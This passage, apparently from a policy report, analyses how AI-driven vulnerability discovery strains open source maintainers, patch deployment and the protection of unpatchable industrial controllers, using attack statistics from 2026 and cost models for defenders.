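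A team can also raise its output by reviewing carelessly. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are good, and a hurried reviewer accepts all 60 plus 10 of the 40 bad ones. One in seven accepted drafts is then defective, twice the rate Li and Paxson found. Le and colleagues call a patch that blocks only the known attack "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it hides the flaw from the people who would otherwise repair it.

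Automatic checks can shorten reviews and catch some bad drafts. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them as well as reading them, and to keep an expert as the final reviewer. In PatchBench, 81.7% of the best agent's patches survived the extra attacks. Discarding the others automatically would raise the usable share of the drafts reviewers see from 59% to 72%. Shen and colleagues tested for unwanted changes in behaviour by comparing each patch with a correct fix. This test is harder to automate because a maintainer doesn't have a correct fix yet. Maintainers can compare the patched program with the flawed one instead, although a correct fix sometimes changes the output too.

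None of the three studies tested whether a patch could also fit older releases, so each backport would add to the team's hours.

### Owners who search their own code

Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. Mozilla had built the AI search into its existing fuzzing system, which creates test cases, removes duplicates, files the bugs, checks the patches and passes them on for release. At eight hours each, 423 fixes would take 21 people a month of full-time work. Mozilla can assign that many people to Firefox, unlike a volunteer project.

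Google's Chrome team is also fixing the flaws that outsiders report a little faster than the 50 days it took in the early 2020s. It has done so while dealing with many more flaws in its own code.

Vendors that get reports through the Zero Day Initiative are slower and have not improved. Their median time to fix a flaw has stayed around 100 days or more since 2016, perhaps because many of them use the full 120 days they are allowed. Under Project Zero's shorter deadline, Shen and colleagues put the average for 2021 at 52 days. The two programmes report to different vendors, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Lbath and colleagues find no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix across the public records, so even if AI drafts have helped individual teams, users of most products are not yet getting fixes sooner.

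### Who does the work when maintainers cannot

Repairing the roughly 4,500 reported flaws still unfixed in Anthropic's count would cost about $3.6 million if each took eight hours at $100 an hour. That is three times what OpenAI spent on one search of the Linux kernel. The software industry could easily afford it, but the work is spread over hundreds of projects, and few people know any one of them well enough to fix it quickly.

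The money also goes to a few places. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. That would pay for about 12 full-time experts for a year at $100 an hour. Most companies that use open source code never pay for it, and each can hope that someone else will.

Some companies and foundations have responded by forming coalitions. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes five announced between May and July. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, Chainguard launched Athena, the Linux Foundation started Akrites, its financial-sector forum set up OSERA, and Nvidia introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. Chainguard says banks came to it because AI models had found flaws that the banks were not equipped to fix.

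Companies in a coalition can share the cost of repairs, but they will naturally start with the software they use. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to serve Red Hat's business customers. Five coalitions can also send one maintainer five versions of the same report, as researchers using the same tools already do.

Public money can reach projects that no company cares about. The US government's Gold Eagle programme, launched in July, is to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. It carries the same risk of leaks and theft as Europe's reporting rules. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays directly for work on open source software. OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up* credits the agency and the Alpha-Omega initiative with strengthening security across the foundation's JavaScript projects, but it gives no figures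 for the improvement and ends by asking companies to become members. As evidence of the need, it says that one project, Node.js, received over 30 reports in a month, up from three in the same period a year earlier. Grants depend on budgets that politicians can cut, as the near lapse of the CVE contract showed.

Paid support puts the cost on the users who benefit, but curl's July experiment with it attracted no new customers. Distributors such as Red Hat already earn money by repairing the copies they ship, without waiting for the original project. They repair what their customers run, and Red Hat by default leaves low-severity flaws alone in its older products. When distributors write separate patches, they repeat the work and may miss each other's mistakes. Unless they send the repair back to the original project, everyone who gets the program from there still has the flaw.

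Anyone may fork an open source project, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. In Chainguard's *The hardest fork*, the company's founder guesses that ordinary disclosure can work for at most half of all projects, and he wants one trusted organisation to act as "maintainer of last resort" for the rest. It would take over projects whose maintainers can't or won't repair them, and users would install its versions. Without such an organisation, he expects each cloud provider to keep its own copies, leaving users to work out which copy contains which fixes.

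Chainguard sells ready-made, repaired versions of open source software, so the proposal resembles its own business. The post says the organisation should be neutral, which a vendor with paying customers is not. During the PHP2Shell embargo, Chainguard shipped the fix to its own customers before other users could get it. Moving millions of users to one organisation's copies would also give attackers a single target, and an original maintainer who returned might find that the users had left.

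The founder also argues that AI makes thousands of forks affordable. PatchBench gives reason to doubt this, since all 11 agents failed on the same 31% of its flaws. A maintainer of last resort would work mostly on abandoned code, where reviewing a draft takes longest because nobody is left who knows what the program was supposed to do. In the example above, a long review makes drafts add work instead of saving it. The founder doesn't claim to know whether forks would work, writing "I honestly have no idea".

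## Installing fixes quickly without causing outages

A fix protects nobody until operators, the people who run the software on their own machines, install it. An operator has to learn that the fix exists, test it, install it, and confirm that no unfixed copies remain.

A flaw in Java shows why this takes time. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, according to a New York Times estimate quoted in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Researchers at Calif, the firm that had reported PHP2Shell, found the flaw with the help of AI. A short string of letters can corrupt Java's memory and give an attacker control of the server (Otto, 2026, *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*). Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix on 17 November 2026.

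Finding every copy of Java was harder than learning of the fix, which CISA publicised the same evening. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to search their software inventories for Java, including copies bundled inside other companies' products, and to start with systems that face the internet. As with curl, each bundled copy needs its own update from the product's maker. Cisco and Red Hat were still working on fixes on 19 November, when *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the first attempts to use the flaw. Nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack.

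### More fixes than operators can install

Oracle's November update contained 652 security patches, only 11 of them for Java (Cerrudo, *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws*, 2026). Its April update had 481, by Oracle's count (2026). Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July, a record at the time. In October it fixed over 1,400, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

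Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes into a monthly package and nobody runs every product, so no operator installs 1,400 separate fixes. But each package needs testing and often a restart, on every machine. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. At $100 an hour, that many full-time contractors would cost about $200 million a year, which few organisations could pay.

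Operators were falling behind before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches tracks the flaws in CISA's known-exploited catalogue, which lists vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of attack. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The measure is strict, since a flaw doesn't count as fully fixed if a single laptop remains unpatched. The median organisation had only 16 listed flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the surge can't explain the decline.

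Growing volume explains it better. Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon's patching data, counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. The table uses Abbasi's figures for flaws in CISA's catalogue (Abbasi 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Still open 28 days after the listing | 27% | 35% |
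| Fixed by day 28 | about 216 million | about 343 million |

Operators fixed nearly 60% more instances within four weeks of a listing than the year before, but a larger share stayed open. Some of the increase in fixes may come from Qualys watching more machines. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure is much longer, at 43 days, probably because it covers the time until an organisation has dealt with its last machine, while the nine days are for a typical machine.

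Verizon suggests that these numbers may reflect a limit on how fast any process can go when people must approve each change. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap, but his company sells automatic repair. His data do show that the typical repair has not become faster despite several years of new tools and official deadlines.

### How soon attackers arrive

How much the delay matters depends on when attacks begin, and the published measures seem to contradict each other.

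| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from the fix to the first observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023, an estimated minus 7 days in 2025 |
| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck's catalogue | Median time to evidence of attack, for all attacked flaws | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |

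A negative time means that attackers exploited a flaw before there was a fix. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after their fixes come out, and a tenth 100 days before its fix. The mean is then minus 7.3 days, while the median is 3 days. A few long-running zero-day attacks can therefore push Mandiant's figure below zero, even if attackers are no quicker to exploit flaws once fixes are published. Operators can't install a fix before it exists, so the median is the better guide to how quickly they should install one.

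The median that Lbath and colleagues calculated from CISA's catalogue has a different weakness, because it uses the date CISA listed each flaw, which can be long after the first attack. In January 2026, Oracle fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds maximum-severity Oracle flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* reports that a honeypot recorded attacks on it between 22 January and 3 February. CISA listed the flaw on 24 August and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. The Stack's *CISA spots Oracle bug exploitation seven months after patch* calls this the agency's tightest deadline. An operator who waited for the listing would have been exposed for seven months. This delay doesn't lengthen the median, because Lbath and colleagues count only flaws listed within 90 days.

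VulnCheck's list has just over 5,000 flaws, two or three times as many as CISA's. Patrick Garrity, who analyses the list, said on the podcast Open Source Security that VulnCheck accepts any credible public evidence of an attack, including hits on decoy machines, and covers old devices and WordPress plug-ins that CISA mostly leaves out. VulnCheck's median is probably so much longer because its list includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication. Garrity suspects that the drop from 120 days to 80 means attackers are moving faster, but he acknowledges that better detection could also explain it.

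The two catalogues agree more closely on flaws that attackers are already using by the time they are disclosed. Of the flaws that CISA lists within 90 days, between 24% and 30% are listed on or before the day of their CVE record. Attackers had used 29% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data by the day of disclosure in 2025, and 23% in the first half of 2026. Public exploit code also came out later in 2026, a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with a day or two in the previous six years, even though exploits have been built from public fixes within hours in laboratory tests.

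Most flaws never appear in either catalogue. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) gives VulnCheck's estimate that the share of flaws attackers use has stayed near 1.4%. If the total doubled and the share held steady, the number of attacked flaws would also have doubled, but Garrity said that in the first half of 2026 CVE records rose 45% and attacked flaws rose only 5% to 10%. These figures could both be right if attacks picked up after June, or if the 1.4% covers flaws from all years and so changes slowly. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published this autumn.

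A small share of vulnerabilities can still do a lot of damage. In Verizon's latest report, exploiting a vulnerability overtook using a stolen password as the most common way into an organisation's network, for the first time in 19 years.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Three official sources suggest that attacks increased after these measurements. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that attackers using AI tools had caused a marked rise in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled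 campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

The Japanese daily rate is about eight times the spring rate, but it counts organisations that reported a breach, whatever the cause. Some intruders will have used stolen passwords, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports. Investigators think many of the cases involved AI but have not established how many.

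The catalogues could not show this rise yet, because Lbath and colleagues measured only records at least 104 days old, which excludes anything published after mid-July. A flaw published on 31 October won't be old enough until 12 February 2027. The catalogues are also unsuited to measuring this kind of change, because they list a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and such attacks would add victims without adding many flaws to a catalogue.

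The agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, installing known fixes promptly matters more now than in the spring, even though the median time to attack has not changed.

### Updates that break things

Operators have a good reason to test before they install. In one week of November 2026, a series of outages hit large American organisations. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the official explanations:

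| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, which the company traced to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
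| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" on an internal network for classified messages |

Of the five outages, officials have linked only the NSA's to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the agency installed the PHP fixes. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused any of them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and did not say what its network fix was for. Hendrix and Faler write that the week suggests the rush to patch is breaking things. That is plausible for the NSA, but one confirmed case in five is weak evidence for a general claim.

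Testing also has limits. The Microsoft defect went unnoticed for months, so two weeks of tests would probably have missed it.

Waiting for people to install each update by hand also leaves machines vulnerable for longer. One study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, which Lbath and colleagues rate as moderate evidence, found that fixes reached half the machines in 27 days when programs updated themselves silently and in 41 days when users had to update them. Even silent updates took weeks because many machines are switched off or go a long time without a restart.

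### Installing now or testing first

An operator can compare the two risks directly. It is better to install now if:

q × L > b × D

Here q is the chance that an attacker breaks in through the flaw during the delay, and L is the loss from a break-in. The update has a chance b of introducing a fault that testing would have caught, and D is the loss from the resulting outage.

Suppose a company normally tests updates for two weeks, and a break-in would cost it $2 million. An outage of its internet-facing web shop costs $100,000. An outage of its warehouse system, which runs on an internal network, costs $500,000 because deliveries stop. Nobody publishes a good figure for b, the chance that an update breaks a system. This example uses 3%, because a study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that 3% of automatic updates to software components broke the program.

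If attackers are already using the flaw, the assumed chance that they reach the web shop within two weeks is 10%. If there is no sign of attacks, multiplying that by 1.4%, the share of flaws that attackers ever use, gives 0.14%. The assumed chances for the warehouse system are one fiftieth of the web shop's, because an attacker has to get into the company's network first.

| System and flaw | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from installing now | Better choice |
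|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop, flaw under attack | $200,000 | $3,000 | Install now |
| Web shop, no known attacks | $2,800 | $3,000 | About even |
| Warehouse, flaw under attack | $4,000 | $15,000 | Test first |
| Warehouse, no known attacks | $56 | $15,000 | Test first |

The amounts are invented, but the gaps in three of the rows are so wide that large errors in the amounts would not close them. For the web shop, the choice depends almost entirely on whether attackers are using the flaw.

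The surge in discoveries changes the second row. If one package repairs two such flaws in the web shop's software, waiting costs $5,600 and installing now is better. With 50 flaws in the package, the chance of a break-in during the two weeks is almost 7%, and waiting costs about $135,000. A larger package may be more likely to break something, but b would have to rise above 100% for waiting to be better. As vendors put more fixes into each release, operators have less reason to delay installing it on exposed machines, even when they know of no attack.

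The third row could change for a different reason, since waiting becomes the worse choice for the warehouse once a break-in is nearly four times as likely as assumed. If the Japanese figures reflect a real eightfold rise in intrusions, companies that have always taken their time testing internal updates should reconsider.

Tests can also be much shorter. If the 10% risk spreads evenly over the two weeks, each hour of delay costs the web shop about $600. A test that catches every fault is worth $3,000, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than five hours. An automated test suite can finish in that time, and so can a staged installation, in which the operator updates a few machines and watches them before updating the rest.

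### Updating by default, ranking or containing

In May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that had accumulated over decades. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, it advised them to protect internet-facing systems first, automate updates where possible, plan to patch more often, and consider whether old technology that nobody can secure is still worth keeping.

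**Updating by default** means people don't have to decide about each fix. It suits laptops, browsers and phones, where one broken machine does little harm and there are too many to check by hand. In May, Microsoft made security updates that need no restart the default on eligible company devices, which removes one common reason for delay. A bad update could reach everyone at once, so the supplier has to release updates in stages.

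Default updating helps software developers too. In the study behind the 3% figure, projects accepted 65% of the security updates a tool proposed for their components. Another study found that most projects kept outdated components.

Ranking flaws by evidence of attack cuts the list to a manageable length. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 attacked flaws to fix in a year, but organisations finished fixing only about a quarter of theirs. Ranking helps operators choose which flaws to fix, but they still have to find every affected machine and get permission to restart it. A flaw also moves up the list only after someone has been attacked. Qualys found that some organisations do better by predicting which flaws attackers will want and repairing them before CISA lists them. In 2025 operators repaired 63.7 million instances this way, 30% more than a year earlier, but the list grew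 faster.

Widely used programs that can be reached from the internet, such as Oracle's WebLogic server and website builders like WordPress, are good candidates for early repair. Garrity says attackers target them over and over. He also sees significantly more flaws being attacked in AI products, including tools that connect language models to a company's own data. Attackers steal passwords from these systems and use the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

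**Limiting the damage in advance** lowers L, q or both, and works before anyone knows about the flaw. Google's Site Isolation, which keeps each website in a separate process in Chrome, covers 94 previously reported flaws that let one site read another's data. Reports of such flaws fell from nine to two in six months. Lbath and colleagues rate this as moderate evidence. They find only expert opinion to support the other common advice, giving each user and program as few permissions as possible.

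Barriers give owners more time to install a fix, but they usually don't replace it. If a filter in front of the web shop stopped 90% of attacks, waiting two weeks to fix a flaw under attack would still cost $20,000, compared with $3,000 for installing the fix now. For most exposed systems, the best plan is to update by default, test in hours instead of weeks, and use barriers as backup protection against flaws that attackers find first. Owners of equipment that can't be updated have to rely on barriers alone.

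## Protecting equipment that cannot be patched

Many of the machines that will never get a fix are programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Rockwell Automation discontinued its MicroLogix 1100 controller on 30 April 2022, and Forescout, an industrial security company, expects no further patches for it. The controllers already in service keep running. Border States, a distributor, says that manufacturers have chosen more than two million MicroLogix controllers and that one model stayed on sale for over two decades. HESCO, another distributor, reports in *Why Now Is the Smart Time to Migrate from MicroLogix to Micro800* that owners can no longer buy most models new or send them for repair.

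### Why no fix arrives

A maker may drop a product or go out of business, and the owner rarely has the source code needed to repair it. Sometimes a fix exists but the owner can't install it. A chemical plant may shut down only once a year for maintenance, so a fix that needs a restart has to wait until then. Other equipment has a safety certificate that covers one combination of hardware and software, and changing either means testing everything again.

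Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and infusion pumps. The US Food and Drug Administration usually doesn't need to review a change that only improves security, but the maker still has to write and test it. A hospital that updates an old scanner's operating system without the maker's help risks breaking a machine that the maker no longer repairs.

Edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect a network to the internet, can keep working for years after their last update with no sign of trouble. In February 2026 the FBI, the NCSC and other agencies warned that state-backed attackers exploit unsupported edge devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data.

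Nobody has a full count of unsupported equipment. Internet scans find only devices reachable from the public internet. On 3 August 2026, Forescout found 349 MicroLogix 1100 controllers this way, 168 of them in the United States.

### Unfixed flaws and missing passwords

Cheap searching looks especially bad for unsupported equipment, because people keep learning about its flaws and nobody removes them:

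open flaws in a supported device = flaws found per year × years taken to install a fix

open flaws in an unsupported device = flaws found per year × years since support ended

Suppose people find six flaws a year in a router, and an intruder has a 5% chance of being able to use each one. The chance that at least one of n open flaws works is then 1 − 0.95^n. The table compares this with a case where people find 24 flaws a year.

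| Device | Open flaws at 6 a year | Chance that one works | Open flaws at 24 a year | Chance that one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported router, fixes installed after three months | 1.5 | 7% | 6 | 26% |
| Router five years past the end of support | 30 | 79% | 120 | Over 99% |
| Controller that obeys anyone who connects | Any number | 100% | Any number | 100% |

With 24 discoveries a year, the unsupported router reaches a 79% chance after 15 months instead of five years. Faster discovery therefore shortens the time an owner can safely keep a device after support ends. It doesn't change the risk to the controller in the last row, because an intruder doesn't need a flaw to attack it.

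Industrial equipment often lacks basic security. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* (June 2022) described 56 flaws in equipment from ten makers. CISA (2022) attributed them to "insecure-by-design practices", meaning that the makers had left out basic protection or built it badly. Nine of the flaws were in communication protocols that did not check who was sending a command. None of the systems analysed could check a digital signature on a new control program, yet 74% of the affected product families had a security certification. The report also found that such weaknesses often had no CVE number, so an owner who checks only the CVE catalogue can miss them.

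New flaws increase the risk most for equipment designed to keep strangers out, such as edge devices, medical devices with a login and newer controllers with working passwords. They add the least risk to an old controller that already accepts any command, but a flaw in its firmware, the software built into the device, could still let an attacker hide there after engineers reload the program.

An owner who shields an old controller with a converter, modem or firewall has to keep patching that device, even though the controller behind it will never change. In April 2026 Forescout announced 22 new flaws in converters from two makers, Lantronix and Silex, that connect older equipment to modern networks. It also found tens of thousands of converters from major makers exposed online.

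### How attackers got in

From 27 July 2026, attackers reached controllers at American water utilities and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could not control it. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026), a warning issued three days after the attacks began, lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and that others ran equipment by hand for long periods.

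More than 30 water systems in Minnesota were among the targets. In Plymouth, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, all connected by mobile phone networks. No city in the state reported worse water quality. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits plant staff with isolating the affected systems quickly. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

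The attackers probably didn't need a software flaw. Rockwell Automation (2026) links no CVE record to the attacks and says that the intruders set passwords on controllers that had none. Forescout found 22 exposed controllers in the affected cities, and 19 of them ran firmware with a flaw known since 2017. An attacker could use the flaw only if the owner had switched on a particular feature, and Forescout notes that the reported damage was possible without using the flaw.

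A campaign that American agencies attribute to Iran did subtler damage. Since at least March 2026, attackers had connected to exposed controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, copied the control programs and altered them, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing. An earlier campaign by a group linked to Iran compromised at least 75 devices, beginning in November 2023.

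| Attacks | Way in | Newly found flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked group, controllers from several makers, since March 2026 | Exposed and badly configured controllers | None reported |
| Water works, July 2026 | Exposed controllers, often on mobile connections | None reported |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Default or minimal login settings, and known flaws | None, according to Siemens |
| Cisco network devices, reported February 2026 | An undisclosed flaw that bypassed the login, then one from 2022 | Yes |

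The Cisco case comes from a federal alert summarised in Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*. It involved edge devices, where new flaws matter most. The three attacks on controllers relied mainly on connections that should not have existed. This record may understate the use of new flaws, since quiet spying is less likely to lead to a public warning than locking a town out of its water tower. But it suggests that exposure was a bigger problem than new flaws for controllers in 2026. In late November the FBI was still urging water utilities to secure their controllers, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026).

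### What AI has added

NSA, CISA and other agencies reported that the August attackers were scouting Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring programs. The attackers seemed to be preparing for later disruption. According to Drives & Controls (2026), the scripts used snap7, an existing public library for communicating with Siemens controllers. TechCentral.ie reports that Siemens said the agencies' warning contained no new vulnerabilities.

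Writing such tools used to require a specialist. In the 2022 research, working out one undocumented protocol took between a day and two weeks and cost $800 to $8,000 at $100 an hour. A complex system with several protocols took five or six months and cost roughly $80,000 to $100,000. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial equipment, says that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". But a public library already covered much of the work for Siemens controllers, so the scripts are not evidence that AI can write such tools for an obscure protocol.

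Finding new flaws in firmware is harder because attackers usually have no source code. In April, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* listed AI's ability to search closed commercial programs as an unknown, although Schneier expected the tools would soon be able to do this with only a copy of the product. Anthropic's test on Windows, whose source code is closed, gives that forecast some support. But the models had used published fixes to work out where to look, and an unsupported controller gets no new fixes. Anyone looking for its flaws has to search the whole firmware or start from a fix for a newer controller that shares some of its code.

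### What an operator can do

An operator has to start with an inventory of its connections, because nobody protects a connection they don't know about. CISA warned in July that installers and suppliers had added mobile modems that may not appear in records or routine scans. Over 70% of the exposed American controllers that Forescout found were on mobile networks. Phone bills can reveal some of these modems, but not those that a contractor pays for. An inventory takes a few days of staff time and stops being useful if nobody updates it.

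The next step is to disconnect controllers from the open internet. Staff who need remote access can go through a gateway that checks who they are, or the phone company can move the modem to a private network. Either option takes some new equipment and visits to each site, and it fails if someone restores the old connection for convenience. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, but the July attacks show that the remaining exposure is dangerous.

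Segmenting the network keeps an intruder who has reached an office computer away from the pumps. Typically, a firewall accepts connections to a controller only from a few named engineering computers. Writing the firewall rules requires knowing which machines need to communicate, and a wrong rule can stop the plant. The protection also fails if attackers take over one of the permitted computers. The FBI and EPA warned that outside installers may have given several utilities similar network setups, which would let attackers reuse a method that worked once.

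Lbath and colleagues found government advice to isolate systems that can't be patched, but no measured outcomes, so they rate the evidence for isolation as weak. Nobody has compared the attack rates of similar utilities with and without isolation. The 2026 attacks are indirect evidence for it, because they reached controllers through connections that isolation would have removed.

A filter can also inspect the traffic that the firewall lets through. A filter in front of an old router or web program blocks requests that match a known attack, but somebody has to write a rule for each flaw, so it can't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows. A filter in front of a controller can let staff read measurements while blocking commands that change the controller's program. If engineers need to send such commands remotely, the filter may not be able to distinguish theirs from an attacker's.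 Schneier speculates that AI systems could scan everything sent to old software and block attacks.

Many controllers also have a switch that blocks program changes while it is in the "run" position. Using it costs almost nothing, but an engineer has to visit the site to make a legitimate change. The FBI and EPA advise checking the program before setting the switch, because it would also prevent changes to a malicious program.

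Monitoring can shorten an attack if somebody is available to respond. Lbath and colleagues cite one vendor's report that 80% of the alerts from its AI-based detection system were correct over 120 days. In a separate test scenario, AI sorting missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from real attacks. Operators also can't rely on a controller's own alarms, which the Iran-linked attackers disabled, but can compare the controller's running program with a copy stored offline. Every utility needs that copy anyway, because resetting a locked MicroLogix erases its program. Staff also need to practise running the pumps by hand.

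Replacement usually costs the most, but it is the only option that lets the owner get security fixes again. The new device may also have newer cryptography, which matters more because of the weaknesses announced in December. Replacement does not help if the owner connects the new device as carelessly as the old one. Rockwell Automation's *MicroLogix 1100 Controllers* page recommends moving to the Micro800 family, but in September Rockwell added two controllers from that family, the Micro820 and Micro850, to its notice about the attacks.

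### A water works with one old controller

Suppose a small utility has one MicroLogix 1100 controller, which fills a water tower and has a mobile modem with a public internet address. An attack has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $200,000 in repairs, overtime and emergency notices. The expected loss over five years is therefore $100,000.

The 10% is a guess, but not an extreme one. Forescout counted 2,844 exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States. If each of the 100 water systems attacked in July had used one of them, an exposed controller's chance of being attacked would have been 3.5% in that month alone. This is only a rough check, because the two counts don't cover the same equipment.

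Assume that a private connection prevents nine attacks in ten, and that each further step halves the remaining risk. The costs are also assumptions.

| Step | Cost over five years | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and a private connection | $7,000 | $90,000 | $13 |
| Then a firewall that admits one engineering computer | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1 |
| Then monitoring | $20,000 | $2,500 | 13 cents |
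| Or a new controller instead of monitoring | $25,000 | $2,500 | 10 cents |
| Only a new controller, still on the internet | $25,000 | $50,000 | $2 |

Moving the controller from the internet to a private connection is by far the best use of the money. Even if this stopped only half the attacks, it would avoid about $7 of losses per dollar spent, more than three times as much as a new controller left on the internet. The firewall barely pays for itself. The utility should also use the run switch and keep a copy of the program, both of which cost too little to affect the ranking.

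Security alone doesn't justify replacing this controller once it is off the internet, but its age might. Postponing a $25,000 purchase for a year saves about $1,250 at 5% interest. Replacing the controller now avoids about $500 a year in attack losses, plus the extra cost of a sudden breakdown. If an emergency replacement costs $35,000 more than a planned one, and f is the yearly chance of a breakdown, buying now is better when:

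500 + f × 35,000 > 1,250

This holds when f is above about 2%, which is plausible for electronics that have spent 15 years in a pumping station. A tested second-hand spare could cut the cost of a breakdown to $5,000, and waiting would then make sense as long as f stayed below 15%.

Edge devices have to face the internet, so the cheapest step in the table is not available for them. Known flaws in an unsupported firewall also accumulate faster as they become easier to find, and the firewall protects everything behind it. Replacement should therefore be the first step for edge devices.

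### Rules that push replacement

The strictest American rule on edge devices is a February 2026 CISA order requiring federal civilian agencies to deal with unsupported ones. Agencies had until May 2026 to list them and have until February 2027 to replace those whose support has already ended, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Further deadlines follow until early 2028, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. The order doesn't bind companies, cities or hospitals.

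Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking FDA approval for a medical device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, list the software inside and commit to providing fixes. The law doesn't force hospitals to retire older devices, so those devices will remain in use until they wear out or hospitals can afford to replace them.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, will require manufacturers to supply security fixes for as long as they expect buyers to use a product, normally at least five years. Manufacturers estimate that period themselves. A controller supported for five years but used for 20 would go without fixes for 15 years.

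American water utilities have no comparable duty to replace old controllers. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during water system inspections, then withdrew the instruction after several states sued. The FBI and EPA now advise utilities to keep a rolling 12-month forecast of products that will lose support, and to set firm dates for replacing or isolating them. If a rule required replacement but provided no grants, small utilities would have to pay for it with money meant for other repairs. Using the figures in the example, a ban on connecting controllers directly to the internet would prevent more attacks than a replacement rule, at less than a third of the cost.

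## Rewriting or removing code to prevent whole classes of flaw

Taking a controller off the internet protects it even from flaws that nobody has found yet. Programmers can do something similar in the code by writing it in a way that rules out a class of mistake, or by deleting parts that strangers can reach. Both spare maintainers from finding, sorting and fixing flaws one at a time.

### Memory errors and Rust's ownership rules

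A program written in C asks the computer for a block of memory, uses it and gives it back. The programmer has to keep track of which blocks are still in use:

```c
char *name = malloc(16);
strcpy(name, "alice");
free(name);
printf("%s", name);
```

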